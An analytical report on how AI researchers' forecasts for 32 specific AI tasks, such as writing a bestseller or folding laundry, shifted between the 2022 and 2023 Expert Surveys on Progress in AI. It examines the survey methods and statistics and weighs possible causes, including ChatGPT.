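# How AI researchers' forecasts for specific tasks moved between the 2022 and 2023 expert surveys

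## What did the surveys ask, and how do the answers become a date?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which researchers who publish at leading AI venues forecast what AI will be able to do and when. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, runs it with collaborators at Oxford, Bonn and elsewhere. Some questions concern broad milestones, such as machines that outperform people at everything, and others concern narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker or writing a bestselling novel. Thirty-two of the narrow tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two. The combined forecast moved earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11. Interpreting these shifts requires knowing what the researchers estimated and how a few hundred sets of guesses are combined into one calendar year.

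By 2025, the survey had run four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time (Grace, 2025, *FAQ*). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results, so the 2023 forecasts are no longer the newest. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

### The two rounds

The 2022 survey ran from June 12 to August 3. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers wrote to about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. These people were a random half of the conferences' authors, and another survey team had the other half. The organisers received 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17%.

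The 2023 round ran from October 5, when the first announcement emails went out, to October 24, with the first invitations sent on October 11. The survey covered the original two venues, three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR. The main account of both rounds is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%, after the organisers offered everyone $50. Respondents from the four added venues gave forecasts much like those from the original two.

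### What counts as "feasible"

In every task question, a task counts as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" within twelve months. The instructions told respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to. A task can therefore be feasible for years without anyone trying it, let alone selling it as a product.

The tasks are worded more exactly than the short labels on the survey's charts. The bestseller item in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire is "Write a novel or short story good enough to make it to the New ...", so the book need not actually make the list. One of the two music items is "Produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", such as a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. The other is "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", delivered as a finished audio file.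 The laundry item is "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee."

The wording of all 32 recurring tasks stayed the same from 2022 to 2023. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Area | Recurring tasks |
|---|---|
| Language and speech | Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document; translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films; translate text about as well as a fluent amateur; handle phone banking; transcribe accented speech in noise; read text aloud like a voice actor |
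| Images and video | Sort images into classes never seen before; recognise an object after one picture; film a scene from a new angle |
| Mathematics and physics | Prove publishable theorems; match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest; work out the equations governing a virtual world |
| Games | Go after only as many games as a human plays; StarCraft 2 from the screen; a random new game at novice level; Angry Birds; all Atari games against professional testers; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play; the World Series of Poker; explaining a machine's moves to a layman |
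| Robotics | Fold laundry; win a 5 km street race on two legs; assemble any LEGO set |
| Code | Learn to sort very long lists; write simple Python algorithms |
| Answering questions | Factoids; open-ended factual questions; questions with no settled answer |
| Writing and music | High-school history essay; Top 40 song; song in a named artist's style; bestselling fiction |

Seven further tasks were new in 2023, so they have no 2022 forecasts to compare against. One of them, building a website from scratch that can process payments, is often mentioned alongside the shift in forecasts. This confusion is understandable because the journal article's abstract gives that task and fine-tuning a large language model, also new, as examples of tasks expected by 2028. The other five new tasks are finding and patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source project, replicating a published machine-learning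 study, carrying out such a study and writing it up to conference standard, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

### From answers to a curve

In 2023 each respondent received four tasks, which produced about 250 answers per task. At four tasks each, the 738 respondents in 2022 could have given at most about 92 answers for each of the 32 tasks. An answer consists of three pairs, each a probability and a number of years.

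Respondents gave the pairs in one of two ways. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, they stated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Under the fixed-years framing, they stated how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers assigned half the sample to each framing and kept every respondent on the same one throughout.

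Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are logically equivalent, because both ask for points on the same underlying curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the report on the first round, noted that respondents do not treat them that way. Fixed-years questions produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The effect is large. In 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years from the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years from the fixed-years group. HLMI is the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts. The January 2024 preprint of the journal article (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this and gives the two equal weight.

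Before fitting curves to the answers, the organisers cleaned them. They dropped incomplete answers and those whose probabilities fell over time, since the chance that an event has happened by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. If someone typed "2033" instead of a number of years, they converted it to 10. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the largest figure any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years.

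The analysis then fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. This is a smooth line that starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers define it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches out in time. A least-squares routine finds the values that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot match three answers exactly. Suppose a respondent gives a task a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10. Exactly one gamma curve passes through both points, and it reaches 90% at about 17.6 years. If the respondent put the 90% chance at 50 years, the fitted curve must miss at least one of the three answers.

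The last step is to average the fitted curves. The aggregate forecast for each future year is the mean of the probabilities the curves give for that year, and the median date is where this forecast crosses 50%. The method averages probabilities rather than years because answers in years can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so a few extreme answers would dominate the mean. In the raw 2023 data, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000. When probabilities are averaged, someone who answers "never" throughout adds a curve that stays flat near zero, and it hardly matters how large a number is used to represent "never".

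### How much the choice of method matters

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that some of the individual fits were very bad. One respondent had put 90% on an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In poor fits like this, the routine tends to match two points closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Most were acceptable, though, and replacing the gamma with curves flexible enough to pass through all three points barely changed the aggregate. Using a better measure of error also made little difference.

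The averaging rule made more difference. Taking the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year gives a steeper curve than taking the mean, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. This is because opinion is lopsided, and a minority with extreme views shifts the mean but not the median. Adamczewski showed this for HLMI, for the full automation of labor (FAOL, the same idea asked about occupations) and for four single occupations, but not for the narrow tasks. The 50% year for HLMI and FAOL was very similar under either approach, which is somewhat reassuring because the comparison between rounds uses only that point. The same may hold for the laundry and bestseller tasks, but that is only a reasonable guess.

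Small technical choices can still change a forecast date. The 2022 forecast for HLMI was first reported as 2059 and became 2060 after small code changes and improvements to data cleaning, according to the preprint.

### Horizon and date

Averaging respondents' curves can give a different date from averaging their medians. The simplest gamma curve is the exponential, F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the respondent's median in years. If one respondent has a median of 3 years and another has a median of 15, the average of the medians is 9 years, but the average of the curves reaches 50% at about 6.1 years. The first respondent is roughly three-quarters sure that the task will be feasible by then, and the second is roughly one-quarter sure.

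In a repeat survey 1.25 years later, about the real gap between the midpoints of the two rounds, the first respondent still says 3 years, while the second now says 10 instead of 15. The aggregate falls by 0.9 years, to about 5.2. Because 1.25 years have passed, the forecast date moves about four months later.

If the second respondent had stayed at 15 and the first had gone from 3 to 2, the aggregate would have dropped further, to about 4.7 years, and the date would have moved slightly earlier. Taking one year off the short forecast lowers the aggregate more than taking five years off the long one. A year is a third of the first respondent's wait but only a fifteenth of the second's. The aggregate therefore depends mostly on the forecasts of people who already expect a task soon.

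The horizon is the number of years from the survey to the 50% point, and the median date is the calendar year in which that point falls. The dates published for the 2023 survey are the survey year plus the horizon, so 24 years for HLMI becomes 2047 and 93 years for FAOL becomes 2116. A median date moves earlier only if the horizon shrinks by more than the time between surveys. That gap is 1.25 years, or one year if counted in whole survey years. With a one-year gap, the date in the first example still moves later, but only by about a tenth of a year.

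So a later date does not necessarily mean that researchers came to see a task as harder. Someone who answers "ten years" in both rounds has pushed the date back by the time between the surveys. The same is true of the fixed-years questions, where 10, 20 and 50 years meant 2032, 2042 and 2072 in the first round and 2033, 2043 and 2073 in the second. A respondent who repeats the same three percentages has pushed the task back by a year.

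Tasks that AI can already do are the extreme case. The organisers kept every task from the 2016 list, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it, and the form has no way to mark a task as already done. Because a horizon can't be less than zero, a task's median date can't be earlier than the year of the survey. A task with a median date of 2022 in the 2022 survey must therefore get a later one in the 2023 survey, whatever happened in AI in between.

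The fixed-years framing makes the dates for such tasks even less precise. A respondent who is certain that AI can already do the task answers 100% for all three time points, the earliest of which is ten years away. Any gamma curve that gets close to 100% by year ten fits these answers equally well, whether it crosses 50% after one year or after five, so the fitting routine determines the crossing point.

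## How far did the forecasts move, and which tasks moved most?

Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got an earlier median date in 2023 and 11 got a later one. Grace and colleagues put the average shift at 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years, so the shifts varied widely between tasks. The forecast for bestselling fiction moved most, by roughly six years. The tasks with later dates included folding laundry and assembling LEGO.

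### The average shift

Grace and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.18 years for the average, which does not fit the other figures. With 32 tasks and a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error should be 2.0/√32, or about 0.35. The 0.18 appears without explanation in both the preprint and the journal version. Dividing the mean of 1.0 by √32 gives 0.18, so the calculation may have used the mean instead of the standard deviation, but this is a guess.

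With the corrected standard error of 0.35, the 95% interval for the average shift widens from 0.6 to 1.4 years to about 0.3 to 1.7 years, which is still above zero.

The estimated shift also depends on the time between the surveys. Grace and colleagues treated the rounds as exactly one year apart when they calculated the HLMI date. If they did the same for the task dates, the average horizon shrank by 2.0 years. The actual gap was about 1.25 years, so the average date moved only about 0.75 years earlier, and the interval around that figure barely excludes zero.

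Counting how many tasks moved in each direction, rather than by how many years, gives weaker evidence. If each task were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which they are not. Each respondent answered questions on about four tasks, and some tasks are closely related, such as the three on answering questions. A general change of mood among researchers would move many tasks together. This dependence makes uneven splits more likely than calculated, and it also makes the 0.35 too small.

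Forecasts for the 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year, or 32 years in total, and bestselling fiction accounts for about six of those years. Forecasts for the other 31 tasks moved about 0.8 years earlier on average.

### Which tasks moved

Grace and colleagues chart the 2022 and 2023 dates, sorted by the size of the shift, but print only a few of them. The best-documented shift is for writing a bestseller. According to AI Impacts, the predicted wait for this task fell by more than half, and the new date is about 2030. That was about seven years away in 2023, so the wait predicted in 2022 must have been more than about 14 years, which puts the earlier date at around 2036 or later.

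Translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document comes next, followed by the Putnam mathematics contest, writing simple Python code and answering questions with no settled answer. The Top 40 song ranks ninth and the song in a named artist's style sixteenth. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues put the song in a named artist's style at 2028 or sooner. The date for the Top 40 song is later, but still before the bestseller's.

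The table lists the tasks in the chart's order. Its last two columns come from a separate test that used only the respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing. A positive number means the horizon became shorter.

| Rank | Task | Median date | Fall in horizon, years (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bestselling fiction | earlier | 6.06 (2.42 to 9.70) | 0.004 |
| 2 | Translate a newly discovered language | earlier | 2.52 (−0.66 to 5.70) | 0.11 |
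| 3 | Putnam contest | earlier | 2.92 (−4.94 to 10.77) | 0.39 |
| 4 | Simple Python code | earlier | 2.52 (−0.65 to 5.69) | 0.08 |
| 5 | Questions with no settled answer | earlier | 5.00 (1.11 to 8.90) | 0.03 |
| 6 | Open-ended factual questions | earlier | 2.25 (0.19 to 4.32) | 0.04 |
| 7 | Explain a machine's game moves | earlier | 1.76 (−1.28 to 4.79) | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5 km race on two legs | earlier | 3.54 (0.29 to 6.80) | 0.04 |
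| 9 | Top 40 song | earlier | 2.64 (−1.24 to 6.52) | 0.17 |
| 10 | Translate text like a fluent amateur | earlier | 2.69 (−2.25 to 7.62) | 0.26 |
| 11 | Transcribe accented speech in noise | earlier | 2.74 (1.06 to 4.41) | 0.01 |
| 12 | Factoid questions | earlier | 1.60 (−1.09 to 4.29) | 0.16 |
| 13 | Go after a human number of games | earlier | 1.55 (−1.59 to 4.68) | 0.34 |
| 14 | Equations of a virtual world | earlier | −3.53 (−7.19 to 0.12) | 0.06 |
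| 15 | Recognise an object after one picture | earlier | 1.20 (−2.25 to 4.65) | 0.48 |
| 16 | Song in a named artist's style | earlier | 2.38 (−0.45 to 5.22) | 0.10 |
| 17 | Translate speech after subtitled films | earlier | 2.70 (0.77 to 4.63) | 0.007 |
| 18 | Phone banking | earlier | 1.23 (−0.67 to 3.12) | 0.19 |
| 19 | Read text aloud like a voice actor | earlier | 1.92 (−0.16 to 3.99) | 0.07 |
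| 20 | Random new game at novice level | earlier | 2.40 (−1.49 to 6.30) | 0.21 |
| 21 | Film a scene from a new angle | unclear | 1.90 (0.15 to 3.65) | 0.04 |
| 22 | Sort images into unseen classes | later | 0.23 (−1.79 to 2.25) | 0.81 |
| 23 | High-school history essay | later | 1.24 (−0.22 to 2.69) | 0.09 |
| 24 | World Series of Poker | later | 1.04 (−1.44 to 3.52) | 0.37 |
| 25 | Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | later | 1.60 (−0.37 to 3.56) | 0.10 |
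| 26 | Angry Birds | later | 0.22 (−0.64 to 1.08) | 0.57 |
| 27 | Learn to sort very long lists | later | 0.85 (−2.06 to 3.75) | 0.56 |
| 28 | All Atari games | later | −0.44 (−2.67 to 1.80) | 0.70 |
| 29 | Fold laundry | later | 0.67 (−3.36 to 4.69) | 0.71 |
| 30 | Assemble any LEGO set | later | −0.44 (−2.60 to 1.72) | 0.69 |
| 31 | StarCraft 2 from the screen | later | −0.45 (−1.81 to 0.92) | 0.52 |
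| – | Prove publishable theorems | unclear | −0.08 (−7.36 to 7.20) | 0.99 |

The order shows ten of the 11 tasks that moved later, from sorting images into unseen classes down to StarCraft. The eleventh is either filming a scene from a new angle or proving publishable theorems. Theorem-proving's rank among the others is unknown because it is on a second chart with a longer time scale. But it is more likely than filming to be the eleventh, because its horizon in the fixed-probabilities framing hardly changed, while filming's fell by almost two years.

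Some of the later dates are weak evidence of difficulty. The history essay, Angry Birds and poker were among the five recurring tasks with the earliest dates in 2023, so their forecasts had little room to move earlier. Laundry, LEGO, list sorting and the full set of Atari games were expected further in the future, so this limit explains less of their movement.

The chart also conflicts with the text on truck drivers. Grace and colleagues write that all four occupations in the survey moved earlier, but the chart places truck driver between laundry and LEGO, both of which must have moved later if the count of 11 is right. In the fixed-probabilities answers, the horizon for truck drivers grew slightly, by 0.14 years, which is consistent with the chart.

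Adding four venues in 2023 probably had little effect on the ranking. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 forecasts from the two original conferences with those from the new venues, and the dates were within 0.6 years for 30 of the 32 tasks. They differed by 1.3 years for phone banking and 4.5 years for all Atari games, so the later date for the Atari task may be partly due to the change in respondents.

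### How firm are the changes for single tasks?

The table's last two columns come from a test that compares the 2022 and 2023 answers to one question: in how many years will the task have a 50% chance of being feasible? About 125 people per task answered it in 2023, but at most about 46 did in 2022, so many of the intervals are wide. The interval for the Putnam contest runs from a horizon 11 years shorter to one five years longer.

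Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the means of the rest. This prevents a few answers of "10,000 years" from determining the result. The bootstrap version redraws samples from the answers many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The trimmed mean fell for 27 of the 32 tasks, and seven of the falls have a p-value below 0.05. Bestselling fiction is the clearest, with a fall of 6.06 years and p = 0.0038. The other six are:

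- translating speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films
- transcribing accented speech in noise
- answering questions with no settled answer
- winning a 5 km street race on two legs
- filming a scene from a new angle
- answering open-ended factual questions

Even if no horizon had changed, one or two of the 32 tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance, so seven is more than luck would usually produce. It is harder to tell which of the seven changes are real. The Bonferroni correction, a strict guard against false positives, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0016. No task has a p-value below that, including the bestseller.

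A bigger problem for anyone interested in dates is that the test compares horizons, which would have fallen by about 1.25 years even if nobody's expected date had changed. The right baseline is therefore a fall of about 1.25 years, not zero.

Measured against 1.25 years, only bestselling fiction has a clearly earlier date, because it is the only task whose whole interval lies above that figure. The intervals for the equations of a virtual world, StarCraft and Angry Birds lie wholly below it, so by this measure their dates moved later. Four clear changes out of 32 is not far above what chance would give, and three of the four are in the opposite direction from the headline result.

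The details depend on the gap assumed between the surveys. If they count as one year apart, transcription and questions with no settled answer join the bestseller, and Angry Birds drops out. The trimmed means fell by more than 1.25 years for 19 tasks and by more than one year for 23. The published count of 21 is between the two, so the aggregate forecasts and the trimmed means give a similar overall picture.

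The two measures agree less well on individual tasks. The equations task is the oddest case, because its aggregate date moved earlier but its horizon in the fixed-probabilities framing grew by 3.5 years. The aggregate also includes the fixed-years half of the sample, and it averages whole curves instead of trimmed answers. Either difference could explain the mismatch. Translating speech from subtitled films has the second-lowest p-value but ranks seventeenth on the chart. The bestseller task comes first on both measures. Below it, a difference of a few places in the ranking means very little.

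### Compared with the broad milestones

Forecasts for machines that outperform people at everything moved by far more years than forecasts for specific tasks. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts reports that the date for fully automating one occupation, AI researcher, moved 25 years earlier.

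Much of this contrast comes from the broad milestones having longer horizons to begin with. The horizon for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24, and the one for FAOL from about 142 to 93, a drop of roughly a third in each case. The task horizons were much shorter. In 2023, all but two of the 32 were ten years or less. The exceptions were finding the equations that govern a virtual world, at 12 years, and proving publishable theorems, at 22. If the average task horizon in 2022 was between six and ten years, a two-year fall would be a drop of between a fifth and a third. The narrow tasks may therefore have moved nearly as much, in proportion, as the broad milestones.

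A single change of outlook could move some dates earlier and others later. Suppose every horizon shrank by a third within a year. A task nine years away would lose three years, but one of those years has passed, so its date would move two years earlier. A task two years away would lose only eight months, so its date would move four months later. Proportional shrinkage can't explain the whole pattern, because the horizons for LEGO and StarCraft did not shrink in the fixed-probabilities framing.

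The evidence for a shift in the HLMI forecast is much stronger than the evidence for a shift in any single task. In the same test, the HLMI horizon fell by 12.5 years, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4 and p = 0.0001. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 39 comparisons that Grace and colleagues ran, and subtracting 1.25 years for the passage of time makes little difference. Many more people answered the HLMI question than the individual task questions, with 461 responding in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023.

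The shift in FAOL is less certain. Its horizon fell by 37.5 years in the test, but the interval runs from 13 to 62 years, and p = 0.0052 would not be significant after the correction. The 2022 forecast rests on only 202 answers. It was also unusually late, as the 2016 survey had put FAOL at 2136 or 2138 (the journal article gives both figures). Most of the 48-year shift therefore reversed a move to later dates between 2016 and 2022, and the 2023 forecast is about 20 years earlier than the 2016 one.

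The early part of the forecasts moved less. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2029 to 2027, and the year for FAOL went from 2050 to 2037. Both were still slightly later than in the first survey, in 2016, which gave 2025 and 2036.

### Compared with 2016

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the first survey, in 2016. The forecasts had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. They had also moved later for three of the four occupations, the exception being AI researcher.

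It is unclear why the comparison covered only 18 tasks. The journal article describes these as the tasks asked about in 2016, but the preprint states that all 32 recurring tasks were in the 2016 survey, with minor wording changes. Levermore (2023), who checked the 2016 forecasts against later events, also counted 32 narrow tasks in that round. If forecasts for most of the other 14 had moved earlier, the split would be close to even.

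The seven years between the 2016 and 2023 surveys make their forecasts hard to compare, because a task that researchers in 2016 expected within seven years could not get an earlier date in 2023. The forecast for HLMI, which has a much longer horizon, shows how differently the number of years remaining and the calendar date can change. When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, it described the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

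## Did ChatGPT-era progress cause the shift?

Progress in language models is probably the main reason the task forecasts moved earlier, because the tasks closest to what those models do account for most of the change. The organisers did not ask respondents why they chose their dates, so this conclusion rests on the pattern of their answers and on what other forecasters did around the same time. The evidence that ChatGPT itself caused the shift is weaker, since one large forecasting community made most of its revisions before ChatGPT came out.

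### What happened between the rounds

The 2022 round closed almost four months before ChatGPT's release. According to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although its underlying model, GPT-3.5, was a modest technical step. ChatGPT's novelty was its chat window, which anyone could use.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 3, 2022 | The 2022 survey closes |
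| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing AI chatbot |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, Anthropic releases Claude and Google opens Bard to the public. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in training larger models |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war |
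| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position on the EU's AI Act |
| July 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude 2, and its chief executive testifies to the US Senate on AI regulation |
| September 6, 2023 | California's governor signs an executive order on AI |
| October 11–24, 2023 | Researchers answer the 2023 survey |

Grace and colleagues call this "an eventful year of broad progress" but do not say that it caused the shift. The journal version also cites the White House's executive order on AI among the government actions. President Biden signed it on October 30, six days after the survey closed, so it can't have affected the answers.

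Many researchers were already impressed by language models before ChatGPT. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language-processing researchers and found that 57% thought recent research had brought significant progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

### Which kinds of task moved

If language models drove the change, forecasts for language and creative tasks should have moved more than those for games and robots. Grace and colleagues did not publish this comparison, but they report how much each task's horizon fell among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing. We grouped the tasks and calculated the averages below from those figures, except in the last column, which uses the aggregate forecasts instead.

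| Group | Tasks | Average fall in horizon | Tasks with an earlier median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech, code and creative work | Translating a newly discovered language, speech from subtitled films, and ordinary text; phone banking; transcription; reading aloud; simple Python; factoid, open-ended and unsettled questions; history essay; Top 40 song; song in a named artist's style; bestselling fiction; explaining a machine's game moves | 2.6 years | 14 of 15 |
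| Games and robotics | Go; StarCraft 2; random new game; Angry Birds; both Atari tasks; poker; laundry; LEGO; 5 km race | 1.0 years | 3 of 10 |
| Vision, mathematics and other | Sorting images into unseen classes; recognising an object after one picture; filming from a new angle; theorems; Putnam contest; list sorting; equations of a virtual world | 0.5 years | 4 of 7 |

Forecasts for the 32 tasks shortened by an average of 1.6 years, but about 1.25 years of that is the time between the surveys. After subtracting that time, forecasts for the language and creative tasks moved about 1.4 years earlier, while those for the other two groups did not move earlier on average.

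The gap between the first two groups is about 1.6 years, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. The median dates, which draw on twice as many respondents, show the same split. If the type of task made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 of 15 against 3 of 10 would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring. Both calculations treat the tasks as independent, which overstates the certainty. The grouping was also chosen after the results were known, and someone else might group the tasks differently. But reasonable changes to the grouping make little difference. Without bestselling fiction, the language and creative average is still 2.4 years, and counting the explanation of game moves as a game task changes neither average by more than 0.1.

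A finer split of the tasks suggests that generative AI in general mattered more than ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT handled only text for most of the period, yet forecasts for the five speech and music tasks fell by an average of 2.5 years, almost as much as the 2.7 years for the ten text tasks. Respondents may have expected the progress in text to carry over to sound, or they may have reacted to other systems that generate speech and music.

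### Results that do not fit

The forecast time until a robot can win a 5 km street race on two legs fell by 3.5 years, more than for all but two of the language and creative tasks. Progress in chatbots gives little reason to expect faster robots. Researchers also don't seem to have become more confident about robotics in general, since their forecasts for laundry and LEGO moved to later dates. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because the wide interval for the drop includes 1.25 years, the time that passed between the surveys.

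The high-school history essay presents the opposite problem, because ChatGPT could plausibly already write one, yet the horizon fell by only 1.2 years and the median date moved slightly later. The lower limit on forecasts explains part of this. ChatGPT may also have given researchers less reason to change their forecasts for this task because it arrived about when they expected. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out that researchers in 2016 already expected AI to write such essays by about 2023.

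The forecast for a task could fall a lot even if its date was early. Writing simple Python code had the earliest date of all 32 tasks in 2023, but its horizon had fallen by 2.5 years since the 2022 survey, presumably because researchers in 2022 had thought it was further away than the essay.

The forecasts for the survey's four occupations only partly fit the language explanation. The horizon fell by 21.8 years for AI researchers and 3.5 years for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. Those results make sense if respondents were thinking about systems that write code and hold conversations. But the horizon also fell by 5.9 years for surgeons, whose work depends heavily on physical skill. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.6 years.

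### Could something else explain the shift?

The four venues added in 2023 explain almost none of the average change. Across the 32 tasks, the median dates from the new and original venues differed by only about 0.1 years on average, with differences in opposite directions cancelling out. People who had not published at the original two conferences made up 42% of the 2023 sample, so including them moved the average date by roughly 0.05 years, compared with a reported shift of one year.

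The effect could be larger for individual tasks. Forecasts differed most between venues for phone banking and all Atari games, enough to move the date by about half a year for phone banking and nearly two years for Atari. For bestselling fiction, the difference would move the date by about two months, while the forecast shifted by around six years.

This comparison can't fully rule out changes in who answered as a cause of the shift, because the two rounds surveyed researchers who had published in different years and the organisers did not track the same people from one round to the next.

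Publicity about AI risk is a weaker explanation. If the two public letters had changed researchers' views, their estimates of the danger should have risen too, and they mostly did not. The average probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%. On a separate question about future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the average was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, with a median of 5% both times. Some experimental evidence also suggests that arguments about risk do not easily change experts' minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts' beliefs did not change significantly after they read a short text. But a year of headlines is a much stronger influence than one short text, and publicity about AI's capabilities may have mattered more than publicity about its dangers.

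The small 2022 sample certainly added noise to the results for individual tasks. This noise probably explains some odd results, such as the longer horizon for the equations task. It probably also exaggerates the shift for bestselling fiction, because the largest of 32 noisy changes is likely to be partly due to chance. But noise should affect all kinds of tasks in much the same way, so it is a poor explanation for the difference between language and games.

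General optimism about AI is harder to rule out as a cause, because forecasts for HLMI also moved to much earlier dates. But if respondents had cut every horizon by the same proportion, the most distant tasks would have lost the most years. Language and creative tasks lost more years than game and robotics tasks, even though 11 of the 15 language and creative tasks were in the nearer half of the 2023 list, compared with four of the ten game and robotics tasks. Optimism may have moved every forecast somewhat, but it must have been stronger for language and creative tasks.

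Other answers show little sign of a general change of mood. In 2022, 56% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 60% in 2023. The median answers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, did not change.

ChatGPT could also have made respondents expect more investment, and therefore faster progress in everything. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up AI development. They predicted that another six months' delay and quieter publicity would each reduce the acceleration, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Survey respondents may have reasoned similarly. That would help explain why the HLMI forecast moved, but not why forecasts for language tasks moved more than those for games.

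### What other forecasters did

Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. The weaker version requires a single system that can, among other things, do the SAT's mathematics section and explore every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger version also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car, and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) is the source for the late October 2022 dates, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* is the source for the others.

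| Question | About a year before the last column | October 31, 2022 | After GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | October 2042 | 2028 | January 2026 |
| Fuller AGI | mid-2057 | 2040 | October 2031 |

The weak forecast moved by 17 years, about 14 of them before ChatGPT, and the fuller one by 26, about 17 of them before ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused most of either change. The Decoder thought that advances in language models were probably responsible, which is compatible with this timing. In the comments on Chris_Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, readers placed the turning point around the end of 2021 or early 2022 and suggested possible causes, including large models such as PaLM and a technique that gets models to reason step by step.

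Most of those advances also came before the 2022 expert survey, which opened in June. If researchers had reacted as quickly as Metaculus users, their 2022 forecasts would already have included the change. Many researchers may have been slower to update, and using ChatGPT, or seeing people around them use it, may have led them to take earlier progress more seriously. The survey did not test this directly.

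Samotsvety, a small group with a strong forecasting record, also revised its AGI forecast. In September 2022, it gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In January 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4, the average of its members' median dates was 2041 (Samotsvety, 2023). Nearly the same people took part both times, so a change of sample is unlikely to explain much of the revision. Only one of the group's three reasons concerned recent progress in AI, which was that members had spent time using the latest systems and seeing what others had built with them. The other two were more time to think and less reliance on abstract statistical arguments.

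One forecaster wrote in the LessWrong post *Updating my AI timelines* that ChatGPT was a stronger reason to update than almost any earlier language model. Someone else replied that ChatGPT had made them more worried about risk but had not changed their forecast dates, which were already between 2032 and 2042.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence for a real change in expectations. The agreement is weaker evidence about the cause, because forecasters see the same new systems and pay attention to one another. Hadshar reports that teams in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave other people's earlier dates as one reason for expecting AI sooner.

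Surveying the same people again would at least distinguish changes in their views from changes in who responded. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this in 2019 with respondents from the 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel and has repeated a question it first asked in summer 2025 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), but the panel began too late to record how researchers reacted to ChatGPT.

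## Were the earlier dates closer to what happened?

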